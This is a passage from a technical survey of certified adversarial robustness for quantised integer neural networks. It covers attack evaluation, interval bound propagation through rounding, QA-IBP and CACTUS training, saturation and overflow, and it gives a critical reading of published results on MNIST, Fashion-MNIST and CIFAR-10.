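1. Use the exact simulation that the procedure already requires, and check that it also matches the device on attacked pictures.
2. Run PGD on the simulation with straight-through gradients, many steps and several restarts. Try different score multipliers and keep any example that works. A single fixed multiplier is not enough: in Gupta and Ajanthan's tests, multiplying the scores by 0.1 raised an adversarially trained float32 network's accuracy under PGD from 48.7% to 61.3%, so the attack became weaker.
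3. Run gradient-free attacks on the integer network itself. Include Square Attack and an SPSA-style attack, with test changes large enough to cross rounding steps.
4. Transfer examples from the floating-point original and from at least one separately trained network. Use PGD examples that take advantage of the full radius, since minimal perturbations may disappear in rounding.
5. Round every attacked picture to whole pixel values, confirm that it is still within the radius, and run it on the device. As with AutoAttack, an image counts as correctly classified only if every attack fails.
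6. Attack the floating-point original at the same radius and compare the results image by image. Investigate any large gain from quantisation, especially if transferred examples beat direct attacks.

Comparing predictions image by image matters because many can change while overall accuracy stays nearly the same. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) converted a CIFAR-10 network to 6-bit weights. Natural accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, but the conversion changed 5.3% of all predictions and 24.5% of those for images close to a decision boundary.

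## Training on bounds for integer arithmetic

Rounding disrupts interval bounds less than it disrupts gradient attacks. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and rounding never reverses their order, so the bounds carry over to integers almost unchanged. Training on them is harder, because wide bounds soon reach the largest value an integer format can represent.

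### Intervals pass through a staircase

A function is monotone if its output never falls when its input rises. Rounding down, rounding to nearest, clamping and ReLU are all monotone, and so is any sequence of them. If a neuron's sum ranges from l to u, applying these operations to l and u therefore gives the exact range of its output.

The integer neuron from the first section has inputs 0.30 and 1.20, weights 11 and 7 on the grid of sixteenths, and a bias of 26. Suppose an adversary may change each input by 0.05 and the hardware rounds every result down, as Lechner and colleagues assume.

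1. The inputs become whole numbers from 4 to 6 and from 18 to 20. Their centres are 5 and 19, and both radii are 1.
2. The centre of the sum is 55 + 133 + 26 = 214, and its radius is 11 + 7 = 18. The sum lies between 196 and 232.
3. Rescaling by 1/16 gives 12.25 to 14.5.
4. Rounding down gives 12 to 14, or 0.75 to 0.875.

The inputs 4 and 18 produce the lower end of the interval, and the inputs 6 and 20 produce the upper end, so the interval is exact. The lower end, which IBP finds without a search, is the output of the attack that PGD usually missed in the previous section.

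Rounding can also remove the adversary's influence. If each input may change by only 0.01, both still round to the same integers, and the interval shrinks to the single value 13.

IBP's bounds still widen from layer to layer, as they do in real arithmetic. Rounding widens them further only when it moves an endpoint outwards, and then by less than one step.

### What a sloped line loses

CROWN and similar verifiers enclose each activation between straight lines so that they can keep track of the input. Around a staircase the lines fit badly. Rounding down satisfies

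z − 1 < ⌊z⌋ ≤ z

where ⌊z⌋ is the largest whole number not above z. The output touches the upper line at every whole number and comes close to the lower line just before the next one. Two lines of slope 1 must therefore lie a full step apart, and each neuron can lose up to one step of precision.

These losses add up. With 512 inputs, weights of about ±0.05, and the activation grid step of 6/255 from the earlier error budget, they widen the next neuron's range by up to 512 × 0.05 × 6/255, or 0.60. This happens even when the adversary can change nothing and the intervals would otherwise have zero width.

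Lechner and colleagues consider linear bounds less suited to quantised networks for this reason, but whether linear bounds or intervals are tighter depends on how many rounding steps the input range covers. Suppose two neurons both compute ⌊x⌋ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the true result is always 0. If x runs from 0 to 100, intervals give −100 to 100, while the linear bounds x − 1 and x give −1 to 1 because x cancels. If x runs from 0.2 to 0.8, intervals give exactly 0 and the linear bounds still give −1 to 1. A verifier can compute both and keep the tighter result.

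Linear constraints on a neuron can be tighter if they account for all of its inputs together. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) derives such constraints for staircase functions, whose pieces all have slope 0 or one common slope s. These include both ReLU and rounding. The full description can need exponentially many constraints in the number of inputs, so the method generates only those that the current solution violates. For a neuron with n inputs and k pieces, finding one takes time proportional to n log n plus the larger of n and k. An 8-bit activation has up to 256 pieces, which adds little to the running time. In experiments, the constraints made exact verification faster and let an inexact verifier certify more of the robust inputs.

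Their model allows either of two values at a jump, because these solvers cannot represent a strict inequality. Proofs remain valid, but the solver can return a counterexample that the device never computes. An integer network can avoid this ambiguity by placing the jump between two consecutive integers. The example neuron jumps from 13 to 14 when its sum reaches 224, and no sum lies between 223 and 224, so the jump can be placed at 223.5.

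### Quantisation-aware IBP

Lechner and colleagues turned the interval rule into a training method, quantisation-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP). They describe it as the first method for training certifiably robust quantised networks. For a layer with integer weights W, bias b and rescaling factor M, it computes

centre = Wμ + b, radius = |W|r

lower limit = clamp(⌊(centre − radius) · M⌋)

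upper limit = clamp(⌊(centre + radius) · M⌋)

Here μ and r are the centres and radii of the incoming intervals, and the clamp limits the result to between 0 and 2ᴺ − 1 for an N-bit output. An incoming centre can fall halfway between two integers, but both ends of the sum are always integers. The activation function can be any monotone function that has an integer version on the device, so the method also covers sigmoid and tanh.

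As in other quantisation-aware training, the software rounds the weights and biases in the forward pass and uses the straight-through gradient in the backward pass. Here it also rounds the lower and upper bounds in every layer.

The loss adds up how far the network is from a certificate:

sum over wrong classes i of max(0, upper limit of score i − lower limit of the correct score)

Suppose the correct score has a lower limit of 30 and the three other scores have upper limits of 42, 33 and 25. The loss is 12 + 3 + 0 = 15. Its gradient pushes the correct score's lower limit up and the first two upper limits down. The third class adds nothing because its upper limit is already below 30. Once the bounds guarantee that an image's correct score is the highest, its loss is zero and it stops affecting the weights, whereas cross-entropy would continue to fall as the margin grew.

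The straight-through gradient is less dangerous in QA-IBP than in an attack, where it can make a vulnerable network look robust. A bad gradient can only make QA-IBP training less effective, because the forward pass accounts for rounding when it computes the bounds.

Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. After 5,000 ordinary updates, they raised the radius from 0 to 4 pixel levels over 5 million updates of 512 images each. They fixed the number formats in advance, with a step of 1/64 for weights and a step of 1/32 on MNIST and 1/16 on Fashion-MNIST for activations.

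### A verifier that always finishes

The same bounds drive a complete verifier. It keeps a list of boxes that might still contain an adversarial example, starting with the whole ball, and repeats these steps:

1. It takes a box from the list and computes the interval bounds.
2. If the correct score's lower limit is above every other score's upper limit, it discards the box.
3. Otherwise it runs PGD inside the box. If this finds an adversarial example, the network is vulnerable and the search ends.
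4. If PGD fails, it cuts the box in half along its widest side and returns both halves to the list.

When the list is empty, the network is robust. A failed attack does no harm because it only leads to another split.

The search must end because a box contains finitely many pictures. Lechner and colleagues prove this by squaring the number of pictures in each box and adding up the results. Cutting a box of 100 pictures into two boxes of 50 lowers the sum from 10,000 to 5,000. Every split or discarded box lowers the sum, so the process cannot continue forever. Once a box contains one picture, the lower and upper limits both equal the network's actual scores. In real arithmetic, a verifier could keep halving boxes forever if the smallest margin in the ball is exactly zero.

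The proof does not account for ties, which are quite possible between low-bit scores. The network resolves a tie in favour of the lower-numbered class, but the verifier discards a box only if the correct class's score is strictly higher. A box that contains only one picture, with tied scores, can therefore fail the check without containing an adversarial example, and the verifier cannot split it further. Running the network on every one-picture box and applying its rule for ties would fix this.

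The simulation must also be exact. Float32 represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, but skips some beyond that. With activations up to 255 and weights up to 127, the sum for a neuron with more than 518 inputs could exceed this limit in the worst case. A verifier that simulates integers in float32 should check that its sums stay within the limit or use a wider format.

The method is guaranteed to finish, but it can take impossibly long. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving every pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes. The method's practical advantage is that it processes each box quickly, since graphics processors can run the interval calculation.

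### Results on small pictures

The table compares QA-IBP with the two bit-vector methods from the section on checking quantised networks. The radii are in pixel levels, so a radius of 4 is about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test set | Method | Natural accuracy | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1% | 92% | 0% |
| MNIST | Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1% | 99% | 53% |
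| MNIST | QA-IBP | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Giacobbe and colleagues | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Henzinger and colleagues | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| Fashion-MNIST | QA-IBP | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

Henzinger and colleagues' 99% exceeds the natural accuracy because they checked only some of the test images.

The gains at radius 4 are large, and QA-IBP achieved them on larger networks with a limit of 20 seconds per image. But the earlier researchers verified networks not trained for tight bounds, so the table compares training methods as much as verifiers. A second experiment shows that nearly all of the improvement came from training. Without any splitting, one interval pass and one PGD attack left 3.51% of the MNIST images and 19.23% of the Fashion-MNIST images undecided at radius 4. Splitting lowered these shares only to 3.47% and 18.51%.

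On Fashion-MNIST, the true share of images that are robust and correctly classified could be as high as 78.3% (59.8% + 18.5%). The radius is also small compared with the usual 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST, about 26 and 77 pixel levels.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. Lechner and colleagues varied the weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights during training.

| Weight decay | Natural accuracy | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 4 |
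|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Each network was either accurate or robust, but not both. Larger networks didn't help; they were accurate but had no certified robustness. In CTBench, ordinary IBP reached about 35% certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255, twice the largest radius in this table.

### When the bounds hit the end of the range

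Lechner and colleagues attribute the failure to saturation. A neuron's value can stay within the 8-bit range on an actual picture even when its bounds extend past both ends of that range.

Suppose a neuron has the value 120 and its bounds are −40 and 410. The clamp cuts the bounds to 0 and 255. Because the clamp is flat beyond these limits, small changes to the weights don't change the clamped bounds, and both gradients are zero. The upper bound would have to fall by more than 155 before its gradient became nonzero.

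In floating-point IBP, ReLU would also set the lower bound to 0 and remove its gradient. The upper bound would stay at 410 and keep its gradient, so training could still reduce that bound. The integer format removes the upper bound's gradient as well.

Bounds quickly reach the limit of the 8-bit range, which has a radius of 127.5. If every layer uses the same step, then at the growth rate estimated earlier for standard initial weights and 1,000 inputs, a radius of 4 grows to 72 after one layer and about 2,600 after the next linear operation.

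If every neuron in a layer saturates this way, each one passes the interval from 0 to 255 to the next layer, whatever the picture. The bounds on the scores are then the same for all pictures, and the weights before that layer get no gradient. At best, the later layers could learn to certify a single class for every picture.

This probably explains the row with 83.1% natural and 0% certified accuracy. The QA-IBP loss contains only bounds, but at a radius of zero these equal the network's scores, so the loss trains the network for natural accuracy. As the radius grew, the bounds presumably saturated and training stalled, which left the network accurate but not robust. Stronger weight decay keeps the bounds inside the range by making the weights smaller, but it also lowers accuracy.

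The fixed weight format may have made matters worse. In the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network, a typical weight of the standard initial size would be only about four steps of 1/64, so shrinking it leaves very few values it can take.

Lechner and colleagues suggest choosing the quantisation range to fit the bounds instead of the activations. In the example, a range from 0 to 410 would restore the upper bound's gradient but make each step 1.6 times as large. They also suggest adapting newer floating-point methods such as SABR, whose smaller boxes should saturate less often. Another option is to give the clamp a non-zero slope only in the backward pass. Certificates would remain valid because they do not depend on the gradient.

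### What the existence theorem proves

Lechner and colleagues also proved that robust integer networks exist for one-dimensional data. For any finite set of labelled points on a k-bit grid, spaced at least 2ε apart, there is a quantised ReLU network that correctly labels every grid point less than ε from one of them.

The proof works by memorisation. Only finitely many grid points lie within the radius, so the network needs one small group of neurons for each. The group for the point p outputs 1 if the input z equals p and 0 at every other whole number. The printed formula contains a slip and equals 0 everywhere on the grid. This version works:

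ReLU(z − p + 1) − ReLU(z − p) + ReLU(p − z + 1) − ReLU(p − z) − 1

At z = p it gives 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1, and at z = p + 1 it gives 2 − 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. The network is the sum of the groups, each multiplied by its label. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of grid points. The theorem does not cover images or inputs outside the memorised regions.

Lechner and colleagues add that networks with continuous activation functions in real arithmetic cannot match this result. Their example has three points, with the label −1 at −2 and 2 and the label 1 at 0, and a radius of 1. But a simple ReLU network succeeds:

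f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|

It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond, so it is correct at every distance below 1 from each point. Lechner and colleagues define robustness to cover only distances below the radius.

The source they cite for the claim, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), proves the narrower result that no ReLU network lets IBP prove robustness for these three points at every radius below 1. A continuous network that is correct everywhere between the boundaries must output 0 at −1 and 1. The paper proves that IBP's interval contains 0 for some box strictly between those points. For f, IBP computes a lower limit of 1 − 2a on the box from −a to a, so it fails once a reaches one half. The paper also proves that robust ReLU networks always exist for one-dimensional data, which is the real-arithmetic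 counterpart of the integer theorem.

Networks with a single hidden layer face a stricter limit. Mirman and colleagues proved that if points with alternating labels lie 2 apart, IBP can't certify all of them at radius α when there are at least 2/α + 5 points. For a radius of 0.5, that means nine or more points.

Finite precision removes the obstacle for IBP because it makes the set of inputs finite. Floating-point arithmetic has this property too, so the floating-point networks of Hwang and colleagues also have exact interval bounds.

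### Weight perturbation in place of rounding

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) introduced a different approach, CACTUS, which trains one network to stay certifiable after compression without simulating integers during training. It covers both pruning, which removes weights, and quantisation.

Rounding to nearest moves each weight by at most half a step. CACTUS therefore looks for the worst change Δ that moves no weight by more than η:

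max over ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ η of [ ordinary loss at θ + Δ + certified loss at θ + Δ ]

The method uses SABR's certified loss. Training lowers the worst-case value of this loss, much as adversarial weight perturbation does, but limits the change to each weight separately. If the rounding step is at most 2η, rounding is one of the permitted changes, so the loss after rounding cannot exceed the true maximum over those changes. Training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 took 365 minutes, compared with 296 for SABR.

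The table shows natural accuracy before certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The QA-IBP results come from Xu and Singh's reproduction of the method.

| Radius | Format | QA-IBP | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | unquantised | 71.25 / 58.26 | 79.21 / 62.83 | 75.78 / 60.73 |
| 2/255 | float16 | – | 67.18 / 31.25 | 74.65 / 58.27 |
| 2/255 | int8 | 64.47 / 56.90 | 68.28 / 17.86 | 71.24 / 58.33 |
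| 8/255 | unquantised | 36.78 / 22.53 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 51.27 / 32.65 |
| 8/255 | float16 | – | 45.35 / 12.11 | 48.16 / 31.89 |
| 8/255 | int8 | 32.57 / 20.75 | 42.18 / 1.12 | 49.38 / 28.81 |

At face value, conversion to 8 bits removes most of SABR's certified accuracy, while CACTUS loses only two to four points. Results for different values of η support the idea behind CACTUS. At 8/255, conversion to int8 reduced certified accuracy by 19.6 points with η = 0.1, 3.8 points with η = 0.25, and 0.6 points with η = 0.5. Larger values of η also lowered accuracy before conversion, so Xu and Singh chose 0.25.

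### Reasons to doubt the comparison

SABR lost too much accuracy for the amount of rounding involved. Rounding to float16 changes a weight by at most about one part in 2,000, unless the weight is extremely small, yet natural accuracy at 2/255 fell by 12 points. Ordinary networks in the earlier experiments lost less than one point at 8 bits, where rounding is much coarser. SABR's natural accuracy was also slightly higher in int8 than in float16. A fault in the conversion, for example in how it handled batch normalisation, could explain this pattern better than rounding.

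The collapse also does not occur in Xu and Singh's other experiments. The certified accuracy of a SABR-trained ResNet-18 at 2/255 fell from 45.32% in float16 to 41.23% in int8. On Tiny ImageNet at 4/255, it fell only from 18.67% to 16.45%. CACTUS was still better after conversion, by 3.55 and 0.89 points. These smaller gains are more believable than the 40-point gap on CNN7. Measuring a SABR network's accuracy after conversion is still sensible, but the results do not establish that 8-bit rounding ruins such networks.

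The reproduced QA-IBP also did unexpectedly well. It certified 56.90% at 2/255, whereas the original certified at most 34.1% at half that radius. Part of the difference may come from the network and the training radius, since the original trained for a radius of 4 throughout. But Lechner and colleagues found that larger networks lost all their robustness, and the CNN7 used in the reproduction did not. Xu and Singh describe their version as a best-effort reproduction with the original settings, but they also state that they trained all their networks for 100 epochs, whereas the original's 5 million updates amount to more than 40,000 epochs on MNIST. The two implementations probably differ in some way that affects saturation.

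In int8 at 2/255, CACTUS's certified accuracy is only 1.43 points higher than that of the reproduced QA-IBP. This difference could be due to chance, since Xu and Singh's repeated runs for pruning at 8/255 had standard deviations of about one point.

Their theorem requires the exact worst Δ, but training finds an approximate one by following gradients, and the loss at that Δ can be lower than the loss after rounding. Even the exact maximum would only bound a training loss, and SABR's loss is not itself a certificate. If η = 0.25 is an absolute limit, it is more than a hundred times 0.002, the largest rounding error on the weight grid from the earlier error budget, so training would prepare the network for far larger changes than 8-bit rounding causes.

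The theorem also covers only weights, although an integer network rounds its activations as well. This matters for the certificates because Xu and Singh used α,β-CROWN, which Murray lists among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), the paper they cite for it, uses CROWN's linear bounds for each unstable ReLU. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, derives similar bounds for smooth functions such as the sine. Rounded activations would need linear bounds on a step function, and Xu and Singh don't describe these or any other treatment of activation rounding.

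The int8 figures therefore most likely describe a real-arithmetic network whose weights lie on an 8-bit grid. A device that also rounds activations computes a different function, which the certificates do not cover. The QA-IBP verifier would be the natural way to check the converted networks, since it accounts for rounding in both weights and activations. If the verifier used for the int8 figures did leave activations unrounded, SABR's collapse is even harder to attribute to quantisation.

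### Overflow that wraps around

Clamping the ends of an interval gives valid bounds because saturation is monotone. Some hardware wraps around on overflow instead, so 127 + 1 gives −128 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. If a sum ranges from 120 to 130, its ends become 120 and −126, but the values in between include 127 and −128, which IBP would miss if it converted only the ends.

*Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) studies how wrapping affects training, using a small transformer on MNIST with activations limited to the range from −4 to 4. Its remedy measures the average squared activation after each layer. If this average exceeds the previous layer's average or a fixed limit, the method scales all the activations down by the same factor.

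| Network | Natural accuracy without scaling | Natural accuracy with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 89.15% | 86.95% |
| 8-bit, converted after training | 74.77% | 84.10% |
| 8-bit, quantisation-aware training | 10.88% | 85.80% |

Quantisation-aware training without the scaling did no better than guessing, and 13.9% of activations overflowed. More bits didn't help, since 12-bit training reached only 9.87% accuracy. The scaling reduced overflow to 0.008% at 8 bits. The straight-through gradient treats wrapping as if it had a slope of 1, so it doesn't reflect that a slightly larger value would change sign.

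Hamadouche and Hussain did not measure adversarial or certified accuracy. Limiting an average also does not rule out overflow. With 1,024 activations per layer for each picture and an average square of 0.39, a single activation could be as large as 20, five times the limit. Each layer also ends with a rescaling that can move values off the 8-bit grid, so the tested network is not purely fixed-point.

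They simulated fixed-point arithmetic while training in floating point. *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) belongs to a separate line of research that trains networks in integer arithmetic. The interval rule would suit such training in one respect, because computing its bounds takes only integer sums, products and shifts.

For a network that has to run on wrapping hardware, interval bounds can rule out overflow before deployment. The verifier computes the lower and upper bounds of every sum in a wider format and checks that they fit into the device's range, including after rescaling. If they fit, no value can wrap for any input in the ball, and the ordinary integer certificate is valid. Another method that Hamadouche and Hussain discuss, A2Q by Colbert and colleagues, builds part of this check into training. It limits the sum of each neuron's absolute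 weights so that the accumulator can't overflow. The same sum determines how much a layer can widen an interval, so the limit should also help keep the bounds from saturating.
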